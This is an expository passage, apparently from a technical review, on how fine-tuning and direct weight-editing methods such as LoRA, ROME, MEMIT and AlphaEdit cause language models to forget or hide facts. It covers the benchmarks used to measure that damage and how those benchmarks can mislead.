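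The evidence from earlier sections is mixed. Yang and colleagues trained Llama on the same factual questions with both methods, and only reinforcement learning improved its answers to other questions. Harmon and colleagues compared released models and found about equal losses from the two methods, but those models had also trained on different data for different lengths of time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the method. Both studies measured only answers, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning preserves more of the underlying facts. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a base model to the same score on a new task, one with each method, and then try to recover the old facts that each copy no longer states.

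### Low-rank updates

LoRA restricts what fine-tuning can change. Its correction to a frozen weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + BA

Their narrow dimension r is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the correction can act. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming and mathematics and then tested their earlier abilities. After instruction tuning on code, the model scored 0.509 on those tests with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.567 and 0.559. Lower LoRA ranks generally preserved more of the earlier abilities. However, models trained with LoRA made slower progress on the new task.

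*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both reach the same performance on the new task, so the benefit doesn't come only from learning less. But with some settings of its scale and learning rate, LoRA forgets more. The results in the table above are also uneven. LoRA halved Qwen's loss on MMLU but did not reduce Llama's.

All of these comparisons use benchmark scores. In the experiments by Palit and colleagues, removing a single direction from each update brought back most of the hidden facts, so even an update of very low rank could probably hide them. A low rank may protect more against erosion, which comes from many separate changes.

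### Tokens that the new data never use

Some forgetting comes from the last step of the network, where each token has its own vector, called an output embedding. The model scores token t by multiplying its vector w_t by the hidden state h, and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient for each vector is

(p_t − 1) × h if t is the right next token

p_t × h if it isn't

A token that never occurs in the new data is never the correct next token, so every training step pushes its vector in the same direction and makes the token less likely. The gradient is tiny because p_t, the probability the model gives the token, is tiny. But Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, so a tiny, steady gradient still produces a full-sized step.

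Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters on Korean text, then tested them on the kinds of text from their earlier training, such as English and code. They measured forgetting as the rise in average loss per token. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.66, which means the typical probability of the right token fell by about half.

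In up to six of the models, they also froze one group of weights at a time. Freezing the part of the output embeddings that received the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, without hurting the learning of Korean. They then found a simpler remedy, which was to raise ε, the small constant Adam adds to the number it divides by, from its usual 0.00000001 to 0.0001 for the output embeddings alone. For a weight whose gradients have a typical size of 0.00000005, this cuts the step from 5/6 of the full size to about 1/2,000. The change prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight models. The researchers reported the eighth and smallest model separately because its training had collapsed at the standard setting.

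A tester can roughly predict the risk of forgetting from the share of the old text made up of tokens that are rare in the new data. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia, this share was 34% when the new data were mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.66. This may help explain why Biderman and colleagues found less forgetting with mathematics than with code, since their mathematical text for continued pretraining was mostly English sentences.

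Output embeddings matter much less in ordinary English instruction tuning. When Han and colleagues trained two Pythia models on Alpaca, freezing all the output embeddings prevented less than 3% of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 28% in one model and 40% in the other. Their experiments also help explain why LoRA protects against forgetting, since it normally leaves the output embeddings frozen. When they fully trained the output embeddings alongside LoRA in a small Qwen model, forgetting rose from 0.12 to 2.82.

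These figures measure how well a model predicts text, not which facts it stores. A fact would seem lost if the tokens of its answer had become unlikely in every context, even if the model still linked the subject to the answer. Removing the shared part of the drift after training recovered less than 5% of the lost performance, apparently because the rest of the update had adapted to the drift during training. In OLMo, by contrast, removing one direction after training restored most of the hidden facts. Since adaptation could explain the failed repair, the failure doesn't show that the underlying knowledge was erased.

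### Mixing in old data

The most direct protection is replay, which mixes some of the original training data into the new data. Outsiders often can't use it, because most developers don't release their pretraining text. Even a little replay can help. When Han and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on Korean, making 1% of the text old data reduced forgetting from 0.40 to 0.25. Raising ε for the output embeddings without replay reduced it to 0.23, and doing both reduced it to 0.10.

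The choice of which old examples to replay also matters. Jin and Ren, in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, measured how much a model's performance on each of many old examples worsened when it learned each of several new tasks. The results followed a simple pattern, so they could estimate the damage from another new task without testing every old example. Giving more weight in replay to the examples most at risk reduced forgetting. They too measured performance rather than stored knowledge.

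Replaying some old facts can also protect others. In their simplified memory, Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of 128 old facts. At the worst point of the collapse, accuracy on the other 112 was 50%, compared with 17% without replay. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to 62% against 54%. Replay counteracts the shift that all old facts share, but does little about changes specific to each of the others. Blocking the shared shift at every training step prevented the collapse, but after 5,000 steps accuracy on the old facts was 45%, no better than the 51% in ordinary training.

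## Editing facts directly in the weights and what else it damages

Fine-tuning a model to change one fact takes many steps and alters weights that other facts also depend on. Model editing is meant to avoid this by locating the weights that matter most for the fact and calculating a single change to them. The aim is to correct, for example, the name of a company's director without changing any other answer. But edits also damage other facts, and the usual tests of editing have missed much of the damage, so an edited model's score may not reflect what the original model had learned.

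### A layer that looks up values by key

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored internal activations one at a time. Restoring one in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the feed-forward layers.

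Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix W of one such layer as an associative memory, like the simplified memories in earlier sections. The subject's key k goes in, and a value v = Wk, which carries facts about the subject, comes out. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the subject's key k\*, by averaging the layer's activations at the end of the name over 50 short random openings.
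2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty if its predictions after "[subject] is a" change.
3. Calculate a new matrix Ŵ that turns k\* into v\* and disturbs the layer's other outputs as little as possible.

The last step is a constrained least-squares problem, in which the columns of K and V are the keys and values already stored:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

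Its solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), where C = KKᵀ

Nobody has a list of all the stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, which makes its rank one. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

As a two-dimensional example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Suppose the key (1, 0) occurs nine times as often in ordinary text as (0, 1), so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. We want the key (1, 1) to produce (1, 3). Then C⁻¹k\* is (1/9, 1), k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is 10/9, and ROME adds 0.2 and 1.8 to the second row of W. The last column of the table shows a simpler update that ignores C and adds 1 and 1 to that row.

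| Key | Output before | Output after ROME | Output if the update ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), edited | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 2.8) | (0, 2) |

Weighted by how often each old key occurs, the squared error is 9 × 0.04 + 3.24 = 3.6 with ROME and 10 with the simpler update. ROME keeps the total low by shifting error from the common key to the rare one. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for new facts, but the same trade-off applies. If obscure facts tend to have unusual keys, they are most at risk.

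### Success, paraphrases and neighbours

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They scored edits in three ways, which most later studies adopted:

- Success is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one in the sentence used for the edit.
- The paraphrase score applies the same test to other wordings.
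- The neighbour score is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other physicists, for which the true answer is still more probable than the new one.

The table shows results for 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL, with one edit at a time.

| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
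| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After the edit about Curie, the model edited with ROME wrote that Curie had often worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. It still gave astronomy as the field of the physicist Robert Millikan. Two other editing methods changed Millikan's field to medicine along with Curie's.

All three scores compare only the probabilities of the new and old answers. If a model gives the new answer a probability of 2% and the old one 1%, the edit counts as a success even though the model will probably say something else. ROME did much better than this minimum. On average, the new answer's probability was 98 percentage points higher than the old one's in the edited sentence, but only 63 points higher in paraphrases.

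### Thousands of facts in one calculation

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts with a method called MEMIT. Its update for one layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and values of all the new facts, and C₀ is the estimate of the old keys multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT is only designed to keep the error small. With the numbers from the example and C₀ = C, MEMIT would raise the second output for the edited key from 1 to 2.05, rather than to 3. A lower weight on the old keys would bring that output closer to 3 but disturb the old keys more. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in the 6-billion-parameter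 GPT-J.

The next table shows GPT-J after 10,000 edits. ROME made them one after another, and MEMIT made them all at once.

| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME's three scores are the same as a model would get by choosing between the two answers at random. The fine-tuned model's success rate is also misleading, because its writing became so repetitive that Meng and colleagues called it a complete failure of generation. The model could still write after MEMIT, but its neighbour score fell by 10 points.

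### Gradual forgetting, then sudden collapse

Someone keeping a model up to date has to make corrections over time rather than apply 10,000 at once. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, testing the models along the way. They used four random sets of 1,000 facts from CounterFact. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the models slowly forgot earlier edits, their neighbour scores fell, and they got worse at language tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive.

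Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget almost all the earlier ones and left it unable to do the language tasks. New edits soon stopped working too. With MEMIT, GPT-J forgot only about a third as many edits, and the collapse came later, after roughly 1,400.

Forgetting followed the distance between the edited weights and their original values, which grew steadily and then jumped at the point of collapse. Gupta and colleagues explain that the rest of the network learned to work with the original layer and can't interpret the output of one that has moved too far. The size of a ROME update is

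‖Δ‖ = ‖v\* − Wk\*‖ × ‖C⁻¹k\*‖ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The method doesn't move the weights back toward their original values after an edit, so the changes from successive edits add up. As with ordinary training steps, they add up faster when they point in the same direction. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, summed the absolute changes to all the weights in the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits. The sum was seven times as large after 15 edits as after one. The share of weights that had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value rose from 20% to 73%.

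The accumulation of edits explains the gradual decline better than the sudden collapse. Gupta and colleagues took the ROME edits that had made a model collapse and applied each one alone to an unedited copy, which also collapsed. These edits changed the weights about 400 times as much as normal ones. MEMIT's collapse did not depend on a single bad edit.

### Collapse after a single edit

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched for such edits systematically. To avoid running full benchmarks after every edit, they measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token on ordinary text. A perplexity of 50 means the model gives the right next token a typical probability of 1 in 50. Before editing, the three models tested had perplexities between 37 and 68, and the researchers counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Single ROME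 edits caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the two GPT models, most of the subjects of these edits were single common words at the start of the sentence, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft".

A fault in the code may have partly caused the single-edit collapses. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) later used a corrected version of ROME in *The Mirage of Model Editing* because the original handled keys inconsistently. The denominator k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is always positive when the same key appears throughout the formula, but with two different keys it could come close to zero, which would make the update enormous. The collapses are therefore weak evidence against the method itself.

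Other editing methods also damaged the models. The 2024 study took the 107 facts that had caused collapses and applied them in sequence with each of four methods. In nearly every combination of method and model, the model collapsed within 60 edits. The study repeated the test with 107 ordinary facts, and the table shows Llama 2's performance afterwards.

| Method, 107 ordinary edits | Natural Questions | MMLU, four subjects | HellaSwag |
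|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 18.6% | 36.9% | 57.1% |
| ROME | 17.3% | 36.8% | 56.6% |
| MEMIT | 1.2% | 28.3% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 0% | 27.7% | 29.9% |

After MEMIT, the model could barely answer factual questions in its own words, but it still chose the right continuation on HellaSwag nearly half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A tester who saw only the 1.2% score would conclude that Llama 2 had learned almost no facts in pretraining. MEMIT did far worse than ROME in this test, whereas Gupta and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-J. A method that is safe in one model may therefore not be safe in another.

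Testing an edited model on unrelated questions is a common way to check for side effects, but it can fail to detect that the model has collapsed. One edit was meant to make GPT-2 XL say that Microsoft makes Motion, an Apple product. The model's answers to the unrelated questions did not change, yet its perplexity rose to 6,275 and it scored 55% on a two-choice test. After another edit, the model failed the check with unrelated questions but scored 71% on the two-choice test, about the same as before the edit.

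Gu and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities. They applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then measured performance on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarising and answering questions. Scores tended to fall as the number of edits grew, and a single edit with a method that alters individual neurons brought Llama 1's scores close to zero on every task. The prompts contained no solved examples, so some of the smaller losses may come from trouble with the format.

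Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights and cancels the rest. It preserved over 94% of the success and paraphrase scores and reduced the harm on most tasks. But *ManiEdit* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a harder test in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored close to zero on three language tasks after 100 edits with RECT, each of which inserted a passage of free text.

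### Keeping edits away from stored facts

ROME and MEMIT weigh the new facts against the old ones. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, tries to remove the conflict. It looks for directions that no stored key uses, known as the null space, and allows edits to act only along those. If K₀ contains the stored keys and P is a matrix that projects onto the null space, then PK₀ = 0 and

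(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The stored keys produce exactly the same values as before, however large Δ is. The method also penalises large updates and changes to previously edited facts.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose all the known keys lie along (1, 0). P then sets the first component of any key to zero. If we ignore the penalties, AlphaEdit adds (0, 2) to the second row of W. The edited key gives (1, 3), and the common key still gives exactly (1, 0). But the guarantee covers only the keys on the list. If a fact missing from the list has the key (0, 1), its output moves to (0, 3), further than with ROME.

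In a real model the list is a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, and few directions are completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as empty if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that this makes the null space approximate, and that the small errors accumulate over a series of edits.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the main experiment with the original code. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after 2,000 edits.

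| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit, original study | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit, repeated | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

The advantage over MEMIT is large, but the neighbour score still fell by more than 20 points. A proof that stored facts stay unchanged is of limited use if the model answers questions about closely related subjects differently after the edit.

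Suresh and Hariharan then went beyond the original tests and found that AlphaEdit remained stable up to 3,000 edits but got worse after about 5,000. It also worked less consistently on newer models. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 92% of edits succeeded, but the neighbour score fell from 85% to 60%. Long series of edits harmed general abilities and changed how models refused unsafe requests. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports a lower limit, with both AlphaEdit and MEMIT failing after 2,000 sequential edits. A single batch of 10,000 edits still worked, so the total number of new facts can't fully explain the failures.

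Newer methods protect other parts of the network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that general abilities depend on a weight matrix's dominant singular directions, the ones along which it amplifies its input most. Repeated edits disrupted these directions as the model collapsed, and a method that preserves them worked for up to 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) instead changes separate vectors that a special kind of model looks up for short sequences of words. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. Both results come from the methods' developers, as AlphaEdit's first results did.

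### Tests that gave the answer away

Published success rates for single edits were often close to 100%. Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether users would get the same results. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again under ordinary conditions. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success on the chat version of Llama 2. That average includes one method that scored 1%; ROME and MEMIT scored 59% and 55%.

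Earlier studies commonly used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer as it predicts each next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model begins with "Albert", the test replaces "Albert" with "Wilhelm", and the model can still earn credit for the remaining tokens. The tests also stopped the answer at the length of the correct one, so nobody saw what the model would have written next. Yang and colleagues changed these conditions step by step, using 3,000 questions and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

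| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tokens supplied | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Model's own tokens, cut at the right length | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| The same, with another model as judge | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| The same, but the answer ends naturally | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| The same, with an instruction before the question | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

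Teacher forcing, which supplies the correct tokens, inflated the scores, but in this series cutting the answer at the right length inflated them much more. Teacher forcing mattered more when an instruction came before the question. With the instruction, ROME scored 93.0% with teacher forcing and 85.1% without it.

The stricter test may undercount the edits that were stored. In one failure that Yang and colleagues describe, the model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and then repeated the name until the output ended. It had evidently stored the new answer but had trouble ending its reply, as many unedited base models do. In other failures, the model added false statements after the right answer. The true share of stored edits probably lies between the strict and lenient figures.

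After 1,000 edits in sequence, this distinction hardly matters. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly under ordinary conditions, and at most 11.4% even when supplied with correct tokens. Models fine-tuned with a restricted method did better, at 23% to 53% depending on the model, but they then answered 0.4% to 20% of unrelated questions correctly.

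Tests of the edits themselves can also miss damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and method. Three of the models fell to chance on MMLU, even though every edit still counted as successful and the check on unrelated facts showed no damage. A model edited with a cautious form of LoRA kept the same MMLU score but became worse at judging which documents to believe. When Anand gave it documents that contradicted unedited facts, its preference for its own answer over the document's varied 36% less from fact to fact than before the edits.

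### Facts that should change together

If an edit changes who a model says is president of a country, the model should also give a new answer when asked where the president was born. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for such implied facts and found that prominent editing methods often fail to update them. This is unsurprising for ROME, because it changes the value for one subject's key and its calculation doesn't include the facts that follow from the new one. Even the reverse of an edited fact needs a second edit, because the model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle."

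Later results show only modest progress. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), single ROME edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 raised its score from 7.1 to 17.4 on questions that require reasoning from the new fact, but lowered its score on unrelated questions from 56.7 to 23.4.

### Replaced or outvoted

An edited model that gives the new answer may still store the old one. ROME replaces the old value for the edited key in one layer, but leaves every other layer unchanged, including any that help recall the old answer. The search for v\* only has to make the model output the new answer despite those layers. For prompts that produce a different key, the old fact may be intact, so the edit seems to override the old fact in some contexts more than it replaces it.

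The evidence for this is indirect. When Gupta and colleagues edited facts in the form of questions, the models failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time when completing a sentence instead. After an edit that set Martha Neumark's birth year to 1904, GPT-2 XL completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. The edit did not carry over to that wording, but 1869 may be a guess rather than an answer stored before the edit. A direct test would take facts that the unedited model had learned and check whether the original answer still ranks above other plausible wrong answers after an edit.

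Fine-tuning can override facts in the same way, as the experiments on suppressed knowledge showed. One difference is that an editor can record a small, precise change. ROME adds a single matrix Δ to W, so anyone who has saved Δ can subtract it to recover the original model, apart from rounding. Even when a ROME edit makes a model output nonsense, the knowledge in all its other layers is intact, so a score of zero after such an edit is almost no evidence of what the model learned in pretraining.

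An edited model that still works gives somewhat better evidence of what the base model knew. Its answers about edited facts show only what the editor inserted. A right answer about an unedited fact still suggests that the base model knew it, as it does after fine-tuning. A wrong answer about an unedited fact may be a side effect of an edit to some other subject, even if the edits have a high success rate.
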